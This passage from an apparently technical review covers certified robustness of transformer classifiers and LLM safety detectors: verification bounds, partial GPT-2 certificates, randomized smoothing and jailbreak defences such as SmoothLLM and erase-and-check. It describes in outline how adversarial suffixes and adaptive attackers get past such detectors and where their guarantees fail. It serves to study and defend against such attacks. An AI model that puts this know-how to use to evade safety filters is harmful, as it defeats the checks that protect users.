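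The factor of 3.6 is the best result on any task. The small average gains that Huang, Wei and colleagues found with the same family of planes suggest that the typical benefit is much lower, at least up to three layers. Liu and colleagues didn't compare BuFFeT with DeepT, so their results don't show which certifies more.

Blending can be combined with tighter softmax bounds, since the two affect different steps. Liu and colleagues tested both on a three-layer film-review model at a fixed radius. The softmax bounds from Wei and colleagues raised the proven margin by 1.2% on average, blending by 0.5%, and both together by 1.6%.

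### Which word substitutions the radii cover

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region within a certified radius may contain few meaningful words, which is the embedding gap described earlier. A larger radius doesn't necessarily include more of them. In the toy embeddings from the second section, increasing the radius around "good" by a factor of 3.6, from 0.05 to 0.18, would still not bring in any other word.

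The distance measure affects which words the region contains. Suppose a replacement word differs from the original by 0.02 in each of 256 entries. The table compares its distance with the average radii that Shi and colleagues certified for their one-layer Yelp model:

| Distance measure | Distance to the new word | Certified radius | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes | 5.12 | 1.809 | no |
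| Straight-line distance | 0.32 | 0.483 | yes |
| Largest change to one entry | 0.02 | 0.043 | yes |

In their tests, Liu and colleagues measured distance as the sum of all changes. A word that differs slightly in every entry is far away by this measure, even if it is close by the other two.

A certificate for one position also doesn't cover edits at several positions. Even if one proof covers changes to the third word and another covers changes to the seventh, the classifier may still fail when both change. Shi and colleagues certified two varying positions at once on sentences of up to 16 words, but the average radius was smaller, at 0.290 for the one-layer Yelp model and 0.035 for the three-layer one. All of these proofs assume a fixed number of tokens, so they don't cover insertions, deletions or a replacement word that the tokenizer splits into more pieces.

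The substitution distance is known to be 1 for any input where Shi and colleagues' vocabulary search found a single word that changed the answer, provided the original answer still applies to the edited input. For these inputs, the certificate can only show which nearby words are harmless.

The radii contain some information about how a classifier uses words. Shi and colleagues ranked the words in 100 film-review sentences by certified radius, after adjusting for the length of each embedding, and compared the ranking with human ratings of how positive or negative each word was. The words with the largest radii were rated, on average, 0.01 points from neutral, on a scale where the maximum was 2. The words that seemed least important judging by the classifier's gradient were 0.40 points from neutral.

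Drawing the region around a list of permitted words is a more direct way to prove something about real substitutions. Bonaert and colleagues did this with DeepT for long sequences in which any word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. They certified a large share of the sequences, and checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. Each certified sequence has the same guarantee for a transformer that interval proofs over synonym lists provided for simpler networks. BuFFeT could also verify such regions, as Liu and colleagues suggest.

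## How large a transformer can be verified?

The verified transformers in the previous section had at most six layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers and 124 million parameters. Several groups have recently tried to prove guarantees about models of that size, but most of their guarantees are partial, because they estimate some step from samples or cover only one component of the model. A lower bound on the distance to failure requires a full proof, which carries valid bounds for every input in a region through the whole network to the output.

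### Training the embeddings so that a small radius is enough

Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, verified text classifiers with up to ten layers. They first trained an embedding layer to place related words almost on top of each other, then froze it and trained the rest of the classifier. They checked each sentence in three steps:

1. Draw a box of the same radius around every word's embedding, and use zonotopes to find the largest radius at which the proof succeeds.
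2. Measure the largest distance from a word of interest to any of its permitted replacements.
3. Certify the sentence if this distance is no larger than the radius from step 1.

A certificate holds for every combination of replacements. In one task, a classifier read a census record written as a sentence and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000. The permitted replacements were the 50 nearest neighbours of "male" and of "female", all within a distance of 0.0003. The researchers certified 45 of 50 sentences for a classifier with eight layers but only 6 of 50 for one with ten, although both were 88% accurate. They could not tell whether the deeper classifier was less fair or only harder to verify.

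The other task was detecting toxic comments. For a three-layer detector with 95% accuracy, Chen and colleagues certified 25 of 50 sentences against replacing a toxic term with any of its 50 nearest neighbours. They suggest that such a certificate stops users from evading the detector by respelling a swear word, but this is true only if the new spelling is a single token inside the box, which unusual spellings such as "gopd" often aren't.

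This approach works for a list of words chosen in advance. Swapping words with nearly identical embeddings can hardly change the classifier's output, which is the aim for gender but would be useless for arbitrary substitutions. The researchers also left out BERT, which has 110 million parameters, because they considered verifying it intractable.

### The next-token result for GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* applies the same technique to two pretrained models, BERT-tiny and GPT-2. BERT-tiny has two layers and 4.4 million parameters, and it classifies film-review sentences. For GPT-2, the property to verify is that the most likely next token stays the same. In both cases, every entry of every token's embedding may change by up to a radius ε.

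For GPT-2, the check works as follows:

1. Take the 20 most likely next tokens and compute the gradient of each one's score. This gives a linear approximation of the 20 scores around the original text.
2. Estimate the error of this approximation within the region from the gradients at sampled points.
3. Check that the most likely token stays ahead of the other 19 despite this error.
4. Check that it also stays ahead of the remaining 50,237 tokens in the vocabulary, using a cap on how much their scores can change.

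The cap for a token c is:

change in score ≤ ‖u_c‖ × R

Here u_c is a fixed vector of weights for the token, and R is the farthest the model's last internal vector can move while the input stays in the region. The inequality is valid, but the researchers only estimated R, by doubling the largest movement they measured across 20 sampled inputs. The samples may miss the input that moves the vector farthest, so the result is not a proof. Step 2 has the same weakness.

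An earlier version of *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* multiplied the sampled value by 1.5 instead of 2, and an attack then found a failure inside the certified region in two cases. With the larger factor, the attack found no failures inside the certified regions for 50 texts at three radii. But the researchers had chosen that factor to remove the failures they found in these tests, so passing them is weak evidence that the certificates are correct. The attack also missed a failure in one of 24 cases on a network small enough to check exactly.

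The researchers still call their certificates sound. They argue that they can also calculate a valid limit on the error in step 2, and that their sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of this limit in a small four-layer transformer. This doesn't show that the certificates are sound, because the true error could be larger than the estimate and still be below the limit. Using the valid limit instead of the estimate would fix the problem in step 2, but the limit grows roughly tenfold per layer. At a radius of 0.005, it was 1.15 after one layer, 10.7 after two and 125 after three.

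| Radius | GPT-2 texts certified | Texts on which the attack found no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

At the largest radius, 90% of the texts pass step 3, so most of the drop comes from the cap in step 4.

The researchers obtained full proofs for a modified BERT-tiny using α-CROWN, a sound verifier that, like BuFFeT, optimises its linear bounds by gradient descent. They had to replace the model's activation function and rewrite its softmax for α-CROWN to work. At a radius of 0.002, α-CROWN certified 8 of 10 sentences. The sampled method certified 95 of 100 on the original model.

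The table compares these results with the transformers from the previous section. It doesn't include every verified model. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Input length | Region | Property | Certified | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review classifier, Shi and colleagues | – | 3 | up to 16 words | any two words, average radius 0.035 | same class | – | full proof |
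| TinyBERT, Liu and colleagues | – | 4 | – | one word's embedding | same class | – | full proof |
| Toxicity detector, Chen and colleagues | – | 3 | – | all words, radius about 0.004 | same class | 25 of 50 | full proof |
| Income classifier, Chen and colleagues | – | 8 | – | all words, radius 0.0003 | same class | 45 of 50 | full proof |
| Income classifier, Chen and colleagues | – | 10 | – | all words, radius 0.0003 | same class | 6 of 50 | full proof |
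| Modified BERT-tiny, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | 4.4 million | 2 | – | all tokens, radius 0.002 | same class | 8 of 10 | full proof |
| BERT-tiny, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | 4.4 million | 2 | 8 tokens | all tokens, radius 0.002 | same class | 95 of 100 | partly estimated |
| GPT-2, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | 124 million | 12 | – | all tokens, radius 0.002 | same next token | 20 of 50 | partly estimated |

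### Guarantees about parts of a model

Other work reaches larger models by verifying one component at a time. To study how a language model works, researchers often train a replacement network that imitates one of its components but has units that are easier to interpret. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds how far the replacement's output can differ from the original component's when synonyms replace words in the input. An attack gives a lower bound on the largest difference, and a proof gives an upper bound.

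In an early layer of GPT-2, the proven limit for one type of replacement was below 1 in any entry, about as much as the synonyms changed the model's internal vectors. Both bounds rose in later layers, so the growing limit reflects a real loss of accuracy in the replacement and not only loose proofs. Retraining one replacement network with the proof included in the training objective cut its limit by about 90%. Ladner and Althoff also verified replacement networks for Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters.

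These proofs start from vectors inside the model, not from the text. For each layer, the researchers ran edited sentences through the model, collected the vectors and drew a region around them. A combination of synonyms they didn't run could produce a vector outside that region. To cover the whole model, they propose proving that each block's output region fits inside the next block's input region. At the GPT-2 layer they examined for this, the regions they could verify were about five times too small.

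Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified a circuit (a small part of a network that performs a particular task) that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. To make this possible, Somani rebuilt a model of GPT-2's size, removing the normalisation steps and replacing an attention head with a fixed rule based on the tokens and their positions. The circuit runs from the embeddings through one layer of ordinary units and the rule-based head to the scores of the two quotation marks.

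A check in exact arithmetic confirmed that the circuit chose the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that the choice stays the same if every entry of the circuit's last internal vector changes by up to 0.015. The check took 67 seconds. However, for any given prompt, the list omits some nearby texts, so the result gives no lower bound on the distance to failure. The solver also found a failing input outside the list.

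The circuit isn't the only part of the model that can do this task. When Somani switched off two attention heads, including the one later used in the circuit, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. So a proof about the circuit alone doesn't establish what the full model will do on other prompts.

### Memory and time

Verifiers need more memory than the model itself because they also store tables of coefficients for the linear bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, split this work across two graphics processors. They estimate the peak memory for a network with d layers of width h as follows, where C is the number of coefficient tables in memory at once and P is the number of processors:

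one processor: (d + C) × h²

weights split across P processors: (d/P + 1 + C) × h²

In the second case, each processor stores a share of the weights and assembles one full layer at a time. The arithmetic stays the same, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide networks of ordinary layers. Each additional processor would save less memory than the one before, because every processor still holds all the coefficient tables.

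Splitting the coefficient tables as well cut peak memory almost exactly in half. But this version had to use plain intervals inside the split parts of the network, which loosened the bounds by less than a millionth with one split part, by 2.5 to 5.6 with two, and by more than 700 with three.

A complete verifier can use more memory for adjustable slopes than for the model's weights, because it divides the problem into many cases and stores slopes for every neuron in each case. For one digit classifier, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes and the weights only 1.5 megabytes, so splitting the weights saved no memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested only one transformer, an image model with about 75,000 parameters.

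More or faster processors should also shorten the calculations. For the GPT-2 result, though, the main obstacle is the lack of a valid bound tight enough to replace the sampled estimates. Time is a lesser obstacle, because each text took only about 22 seconds.

### Looseness that grows with depth

Errors in the bounds compound from layer to layer. If every layer made the bounds three times too wide, they would be 27 times too wide after three layers and more than 500,000 times too wide after twelve. Real networks don't follow such a simple rule, but their bounds can widen just as severely. In BERT-tiny, plain intervals reached a width of around 10^15 after passing through a normalisation step.

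*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tested whether attention heads in GPT-2's second layer keep giving the most weight to the same token under perturbation. At a radius of 0.001, linear relaxation confirmed this in 0.2% of cases and interval bounds confirmed it in 27%. An attack failed to change the token in 78% of cases. Both bounding methods started from the same sampled approximation of the first layer, so they had to bound only one attention step.

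Splitting the region into pieces can reduce looseness, as in the earlier two-word example, but it takes more computation. Eight GPT-2 tokens have 6,144 embedding entries, so halving the range of each would create 2^6144 pieces, a number with 1,850 digits. Complete verifiers split the region more efficiently, but the number of pieces still grows exponentially in the worst case.

The remaining radii are too small to include any other text. Among BERT-tiny's 30,522 tokens, the two closest embeddings differ by 0.030 in their most different entry, and the median distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.106. The largest radius in the whole-model tests was 0.002, so even a full proof at that radius would leave the lower bound at 1 edit. Chen and colleagues could use a radius of 0.0003 because they had trained the embeddings of gendered words to be about a hundred times closer together than BERT-tiny's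 closest pair.

Tighter proofs would help only where the model is robust. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's most likely next token in 21% of cases. If any change of that token counts as a failure, those texts are exactly one word from failure, and no sound verifier can certify a larger distance. But such a change may be harmless, because several continuations can be equally good.

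### What complexity theory rules out

A harder question is whether any input, of any length, makes a transformer give a particular output. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that this question is undecidable for a class of idealised transformer encoders, which read a whole text and return one answer. This means that no program can answer it correctly for every encoder in the class.

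The proof assumes exact numbers, attention that divides all its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens, and position information detailed enough to include running sums. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

The question becomes decidable when each value has a fixed number of bits, as on real computers. But Sälzer and colleagues proved that it is NEXPTIME-hard if the position information can take any form, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a program can check in exponential time. Therefore, no algorithm can solve all cases in a time that grows only as a power of the transformer's size.

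Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied a simpler model in which each position attends to exactly one other position and the only position information is whether a token comes earlier or later. They proved that the question is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows exponentially with the transformer's size in the worst case. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same inputs is equally hard.

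| Transformer encoder | Input length | Can a program always decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers, detailed position information | any | no |
| Same, but bits grow with the logarithm of the length | any | no |
| Fixed number of bits, any position information | any | yes, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| One attended position, only earlier or later | any | yes, but EXPSPACE-complete |
| Any computable encoder | at most n tokens | yes |

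The hardness in the proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues comes from extremely long inputs. A small transformer can check that its input is a correct record of a huge counter by comparing each entry with the latest earlier entry at the same address. The transformer's size grows only as a power of n, but the shortest input it accepts has at least 2^(2^n) tokens, which is more than 4 billion for n = 5. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformers that can't encode such counters and may therefore be easier to verify.

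Finding the distance to failure of one short prompt is a much narrower problem, because at most k substitutions produce only finitely many texts to check. For a fixed k, their number grows as a power of the prompt's length and the vocabulary size, as counted in the first section. Sälzer and colleagues proved that the broader problem can still be NP-complete when only the input's length is limited. It is NEXPTIME-complete if the limit is written in binary, because a few digits can then allow an exponentially long input.

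Like the hardness results in the first section, these theorems concern programs that must answer correctly in every case. They don't rule out incomplete methods, such as the transformer verifiers based on linear relaxation and zonotopes.

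## What can be certified by adding random noise to the prompt?

The proofs in the last three sections track the effect of an edit through every layer of a network, and their bounds get looser as the network gets deeper. Randomised smoothing builds a new system around an existing model, called the base model. Its proofs apply to the new system and don't require analysing the base model's internals.

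When the base model is a safety detector, the smoothed detector makes many copies of a prompt, hides a random selection of tokens in each, and runs the base detector on every copy. Its score is the share of copies that the base detector classifies as harmful, and it flags the prompt if the score reaches a threshold. Changing one token has a limited effect on the score because the change doesn't affect copies in which that token is hidden.

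The proof depends only on the score and on how the noise works, so it holds for a base model of any size or architecture. This includes models that outsiders can only query, such as GPT-4o, which Chen and colleagues used as a base detector.

The certificate covers only the smoothed detector. The base detector may still miss a harmful prompt after a single edit, and the language model it is meant to protect may also fail after one. An input that fools the base detector also gives no upper bound on the smoothed detector's distance to failure.

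### The masking certificate

Suppose the noise replaces each token, independently and with probability β, with a mask symbol that carries no information. Let x be a harmful prompt with score p_A, and let x′ be a version with d substituted tokens. Chen and colleagues derive a bound on the score of x′, which one can also reach as follows:

1. Use the same random mask for both prompts. This doesn't affect either score, because each score depends only on that prompt's own copies.
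2. With probability β^d, the mask hides all d changed positions. The two copies are then identical, so the base detector gives the same answer for both.
3. In all other cases the copies differ. Assume the worst, which is that the base detector flags every such copy of x and no such copy of x′.
4. The score therefore falls by at most 1 − β^d:

score of x′ ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d)

If the right-hand side is at least the threshold τ, the smoothed detector flags every prompt within d substitutions of x.

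The worst case in step 3 is a plausible detector, one that recognises a request as harmful only by the d tokens that the attacker changed. Chen and colleagues proved that nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the base model than its score on x. Ignoring the architecture makes the method general, but the certificate then has to hold for the worst base model with that score.

Replacing tokens with random ones instead of masks can slightly increase the certified radius. For the same p_A and the same β (up to a limit very close to 1), the radius is at least as large as with masks. For example, with β = 0.25 and a score of 0.93754, it is 2 with random tokens and 1 with masks. The advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows.

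### The most that masking can certify

Chen and colleagues' main setting for edits anywhere in the prompt is β = 0.1 and τ = 0.000046. The formula then gives these requirements:

| Substitutions | Chance that the copies coincide | Lowest score that gives a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.900046 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.990046 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.999046 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.999946 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 1.000036 (impossible) |

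Even a perfect score certifies at most four substitutions. With a threshold of 0.5 (a majority vote), a perfect score certifies none, because a single substitution could lower it from 1 to 0.1.

More noise raises this limit. With β = 0.9, a perfect score certifies six substitutions under a majority vote, since 0.9^6 is about 0.53. But the base detector would then receive only about two tokens of a 20-token request, which is rarely enough to recognise it as harmful.

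The alternative is a very low threshold. At 0.000046, the smoothed detector flags a prompt if the base detector flags as few as one in about 22,000 of its noisy copies. The system is usable only if the base detector almost never flags copies of harmless prompts, so Chen and colleagues instructed it to classify unclear requests as safe. To choose the threshold, they drew 100,000 noisy copies of each of a set of harmless prompts. If the base detector flags none of a prompt's copies, one can be 99% confident that the true rate at which it flags such copies is below 0.000046. They used the same prompts to choose and check the threshold, so the result doesn't show how often other harmless prompts would be blocked.

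### How sure is the score?

Nobody can run the base model on every possible noisy copy, so researchers estimate the score from a random sample. They replace the estimate with a lower confidence bound, usually calculated by the Clopper–Pearson method. At 99% confidence, the procedure yields a bound above the true score at most 1% of the time. The certificate can therefore be wrong, unlike one from a sound verifier.

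The 99% applies to each prompt separately. For 50 prompts with independent samples, the chance that at least one bound is too high could be as much as 39%.

If the base detector flags all N copies, the lower confidence bound is 0.01^(1/N). In Chen and colleagues' setting, certifying one substitution takes at least 44 copies, two takes 461, three about 4,800 and four about 85,000. They drew a million copies of each harmful prompt, and computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight GPUs.

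A detector in daily use can't run a million copies per prompt, which matters because the certificate guarantees only that an edited prompt's true score is at least 0.000046. If an attacker pushed the score down to that level, a service that checked 100 copies would find a flagged one about 0.5% of the time. It would have to check tens of thousands of copies to benefit from the guarantee.

### Sampling synonyms

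*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces every word with a random choice from a pool of related words. If the pools for a word and its synonym share 95% of their words, the random choices for the two can coincide 95% of the time. With three such substitutions, the randomized copies of the original and altered prompts can coincide with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86, so each class's score changes by at most about 0.14. The classifier's answer is safe if the correct class leads the runner-up by more than twice that amount.

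If every word reduced the overlap by 5%, this would not work for long reviews. Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by building the pools from chains of synonyms. If a chain links no more than 100 words, they all share one pool, so swapping one for another does not change the distribution of copies. Only words in larger groups reduce the overlap.

With BERT as the base model, smoothing certified 87.35% of long film reviews, even though the attacker could replace every word. TextFooler, the greedy attack described earlier, cut an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy on these reviews from 91% to 20.1%. For a convolutional network, smoothing certified 81.16%, compared with 79.74% for interval-based training.

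The noise lowers accuracy more when the pools are larger. With pools of 20 words, the convolutional network's accuracy was 88.5%, but only 65.6% of the reviews were certified. With pools of 1,000 words, almost every review that the network classified correctly was certified, but accuracy fell to 67.5%.

The proof requires the defender to know the attacker's synonym list in advance, and it doesn't cover misspellings or words outside the list.

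### Deleting tokens to cover insertions

Masking can't certify insertions or deletions because masked copies keep the length of the text. Random deletion avoids this problem because texts of different lengths can shrink to the same shorter text. If the noise deletes each token with probability β, it removes an inserted token from a fraction β of the copies, and those copies are indistinguishable from copies of the original.

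*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) proves a general bound based on the longest sequence of tokens shared by two texts. For a fixed deletion rate, the bound gives the formulas below. The last column shows the lowest possible score after five edits when β = 0.9 and the original score is 0.95.

| Edits | Lowest possible score after d edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | p_A − (1 − β^d) | 0.54 |
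| Insertions | β^d × p_A | 0.56 |
| Deletions | 1 − (1 − p_A)/β^d | 0.92 |

Substitutions are the worst case, and they have the same formula as masking. The formula also holds for any mixture of edits, so the example has a certified radius of 5 in edit distance under a majority vote. Six substitutions could lower the score to 0.48.

The earlier methods RS-Del and CERT-ED delete tokens at a fixed rate. No single rate suits both a long article, which remains recognisable after losing most of its tokens, and a short sentence, which doesn't. AdaptDel therefore makes the rate depend on the length of the text. This complicates the proof, because inserting a token also changes the deletion rate for all the other tokens. To account for this, the method calculates the bound for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions within the radius and uses the lowest result.

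Huang and colleagues report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude over the best earlier methods. An increase of that size can come from only about five more edits, because in a text of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, each additional substitution multiplies the number of texts by up to five million.

### When the certificate contains an estimate

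Some published radii are larger because they are calculated for a typical case instead of the worst one. RanMASK, for example, hides a fixed share of the words in each copy and takes a majority vote. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports certifying more than half of a set of news items to five changed words, and more than half of a set of film-review sentences to two. *MaskPure* (2024) lists RanMASK's median radius for news items as 1 when it hides 40% of the words and 5 when it hides 90%, while accuracy falls from 96.2% to 91.1%.

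RanMASK's bound multiplies the largest possible fall in the score by a factor between 0 and 1. This factor is the probability that the base classifier is right about a masked copy of the original text, given that at least one position the attacker will change is visible. The bound is correct if the factor has its true value, which depends on the words the attacker chooses. Zeng and colleagues estimate the factor by sampling, and *MaskPure*, following their approach, sets it to the score on the original text.

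If an attacker changes five words of a 43-word news item and each copy leaves four words visible, about 40% of the copies show at least one changed word, so the score can fall by up to 0.40. A full proof sets the factor to 1 and needs a score above 0.90. *MaskPure*'s approximation sets the factor to the score itself, so a score above 0.84 is enough. The approximation is most likely to fail against a capable attacker, who changes the words that the classifier relies on most. The classifier is right more often than usual when those words are visible, so the true factor is higher than the score.

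CluCERT, a method for large language models, uses a similar approximation. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, tested it with ChatGPT-3.5 as the base model. It works in four steps:

1. A language model shortens the text to its most important words.
2. The method hides some of these words at random and fills the gaps with synonyms.
3. It groups the resulting copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
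4. The base model classifies the remaining copies, and the most common answer wins.

With 1,000 copies per text and 95% confidence, the reported radius averaged 1.58 words for film-review sentences, 3.51 for news items and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. RanMASK averaged 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 on the same shortened texts.

These figures are not proven lower bounds on the distance to failure. Wang and colleagues approximate a factor like RanMASK's with the score on the original text, which assumes that whether the changed words are visible is independent of the model's answer. They also compute the radius on the shortened text, but one edit to the full text could change which words the language model keeps, and so count as several edits after shortening.

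The other two steps also cause problems. The proof needs the copies of the original and edited texts to be identical whenever the mask hides all the changed words. This holds if the filler depends only on the visible words, but a synonym depends on the hidden word it replaces. Grouping the copies also breaks the argument, because an edit can change which group is largest. Wang and colleagues show that grouping increases the calculated radius if it raises the correct answer's score on the original text, but they don't bound its effect on an edited text.

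The masking proof still applies if a model reconstructs each noisy copy from its visible tokens alone, because one can treat the reconstruction as part of the base model. Chen and colleagues take this approach.

### A reported radius of 14.6 tokens

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report much larger radii. They keep the system prompt and chat template fixed and hide a random share of the user's tokens by blocking the model's attention to them. They fine-tune Llama-3-8B to recognise harmful requests from the remaining tokens. With 70% of the tokens visible, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 against a gradient-guided attack.

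The theorem behind these certificates contains an error. Let ρ be the probability that a copy shows none of the changed tokens. The theorem requires the leading answer's score to exceed the other answer's by more than 1 − 2ρ, but its proof gives a margin of 2(1 − ρ), which is larger by 1.

An example shows that the weaker condition is not enough. Suppose a model refuses every copy of a harmful prompt except those that show one particular token, which the original prompt lacks. Its lead on the original prompt is then 1. If copies show 70% of the tokens, ρ is 0.3 for a single substitution, so the theorem requires a lead of only 0.4 and certifies the prompt. But an attacker who swaps that token into the prompt makes it visible in 70% of the copies, and the majority vote changes from refusal to compliance.

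The table compares the reported median radii with the most that the condition from the proof can certify, even with a perfect score:

| Share of tokens visible | Reported median radius | Highest possible radius under the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 |
| 10% | 28 | 6 |

The figures for 70% are higher than even the theorem's condition allows. With the 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence that Cheng and colleagues describe, that condition could certify at most seven substitutions. They also describe an attacker who may insert and delete tokens, but the proof covers only substitutions.

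The defence may still work against known attacks. In tests, it reduced the success rate of the gradient-guided attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. But failed attacks give no lower bound on the distance to failure, as the first section explained.

### SmoothLLM's assumption about attacks

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks that randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each of several copies of a prompt. It runs the language model on each copy and returns a response that agrees with the majority on whether the jailbreak worked.

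SmoothLLM's original guarantee concerns prompts to which an attacker has added a suffix. It assumes the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak always fails once at least k of the suffix's characters change. The guarantee then follows from the probability that the noise changes at least k of them. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, of which the last 100 are the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters at random in each copy of the prompt. At least six of the changes land in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so if k is 6, the attack fails on each copy with at least that probability.

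Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two open models with about seven billion parameters. The attacks didn't suddenly stop working at some value of k. For a gradient-guided attack on Llama 2, with randomly chosen characters changed, the success rate after k changes followed this curve:

success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

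The curve levels off at 1.3%, so according to the fit no value of k satisfies the original assumption. Kumarappan and Mehrotra instead make the weaker assumption that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. For ε = 5%, the curve gives k = 6. In the example above, each copy then defeats the attack with probability at least 92.9%, and a majority vote over ten copies defeats it more than 99.99% of the time.

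The revised guarantee is more realistic, but it still depends on measurements of particular attacks. An attack that rewrites the prompt in ordinary language withstands more changed characters, so it needs a higher k. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes. An attacker who searched for a suffix that survives them could invalidate the measured curve.

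Both versions estimate how likely SmoothLLM is to stop a given attack. They don't rule out a different successful attack nearby, so neither gives a lower bound on the distance to failure. Chen and colleagues prove such a bound for a safety detector under the same kind of noise, using the worst-case argument with characters in place of tokens.

### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs a safety filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. It needs no random noise and no assumptions about how fragile attacks are.

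Suppose an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to a harmful request. Erase-and-check runs a filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these versions is the original request, so if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check is certain to reject the longer prompt, whatever the added tokens are.

The same argument works for insertions elsewhere, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. For a 40-token prompt with up to 20 added tokens:

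| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Anywhere | about 619 billion |

The guarantee holds only up to the chosen number of insertions. It doesn't cover substitutions or deletions, because erasing tokens can't restore a word that the attacker has replaced or removed.

Each additional check also adds a chance of rejecting a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. Errors on such similar texts are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, erase-and-check reduced accuracy on harmless tasks from 96.5% to 88.5% and increased the response time from 0.85 to 4.2 seconds.

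Some of the rejections that erase-and-check guarantees are mistakes. It still rejects a prompt when the added words make the request harmless, as in Chen and colleagues' example, where they tell the model not to answer the request.

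## How far apart are the two bounds in practice?

The gap between the two bounds varies widely, even among classifiers that do the same task. For film reviews under synonym replacement, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack differed by less than one percentage point after Jia and colleagues' certified training, but by up to about 50 points for the ordinary networks that Xie and Alanwar tested.

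These figures are counts of texts under a fixed set of permitted edits. Two other studies come closer to bounding the distance itself from above and below. La Malfa and colleagues computed both bounds for small classifiers, but their published averages are far apart, largely because of how they counted failed searches. Chen and colleagues attacked language models but certified safety detectors built from such models, so their two sets of results mostly describe different systems.

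### Both bounds on small classifiers

La Malfa and colleagues trained more than 20 small networks to classify film reviews and news. Some were three-layer convolutional networks, and others were LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time. Each word's embedding had between 5 and 100 numbers, all rescaled to between 0 and 1. With 50 numbers per word, two vectors can be at most √50, or about 7.07, apart. The researchers call this maximum the diameter and report most of their results as a share of it.

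They took 100 texts from each dataset and examined one word at a time, keeping the rest of the text fixed. For each word they looked for two numbers:

- The lower bound is the largest radius around the word's vector within which a proof rules out any change of class. The proof uses linear relaxation, the method described earlier for attention, in versions built for these older networks.
- The upper bound is the distance to the closest replacement word that changed the class. A tree search tried replacements from among the 1,000 or 10,000 nearest words and discarded those with an unsuitable part of speech.

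For long film reviews embedded with GloVe, a ready-made embedding based on which words occur together, the average lower bound was 0.018 of the diameter and the average upper bound was 0.951. For single sentences from film reviews, the averages were 0.007 and 0.646. Going by these averages, the upper bounds are about 53 and 92 times the lower bounds.

### How failed searches inflate the average

For about 95% of the words in the long reviews, the search found no replacement that changed the class. La Malfa and colleagues entered the full diameter for each of these words. Where the search succeeded, the average distance was only 0.39, which is 0.055 of the diameter. The published average follows almost exactly from these figures:

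0.949 × 1 + 0.051 × 0.055 = 0.952

The 0.951 therefore mainly reflects how often the search failed. The next table separates the two parts for 50-dimensional word embeddings. All bounds are fractions of the diameter.

| Texts | Embedding | Lower bound | Published upper bound | Words with a failure found | Upper bound for those words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | trained with the classifier | 0.055 | 0.986 | 1.4% | 0.058 |
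| Long film reviews | GloVe | 0.018 | 0.951 | 5.1% | 0.055 |
| News items | GloVe | 0.005 | 0.898 | 10.8% | 0.062 |
| Film-review sentences | GloVe | 0.007 | 0.646 | 37.4% | 0.054 |
| Very short news texts | GloVe | 0.001 | 0.679 | 34.0% | 0.057 |

If we use only the successful searches, the ratio for GloVe falls from 53 to about 3 on long reviews and from 92 to about 8 on sentences. In the first row, the two averages are close. But the lower bounds are averaged over all the words, including those for which the search failed. Words with a known failure are probably less robust than the rest, so their lower bounds may be smaller and the gaps between their two bounds wider.

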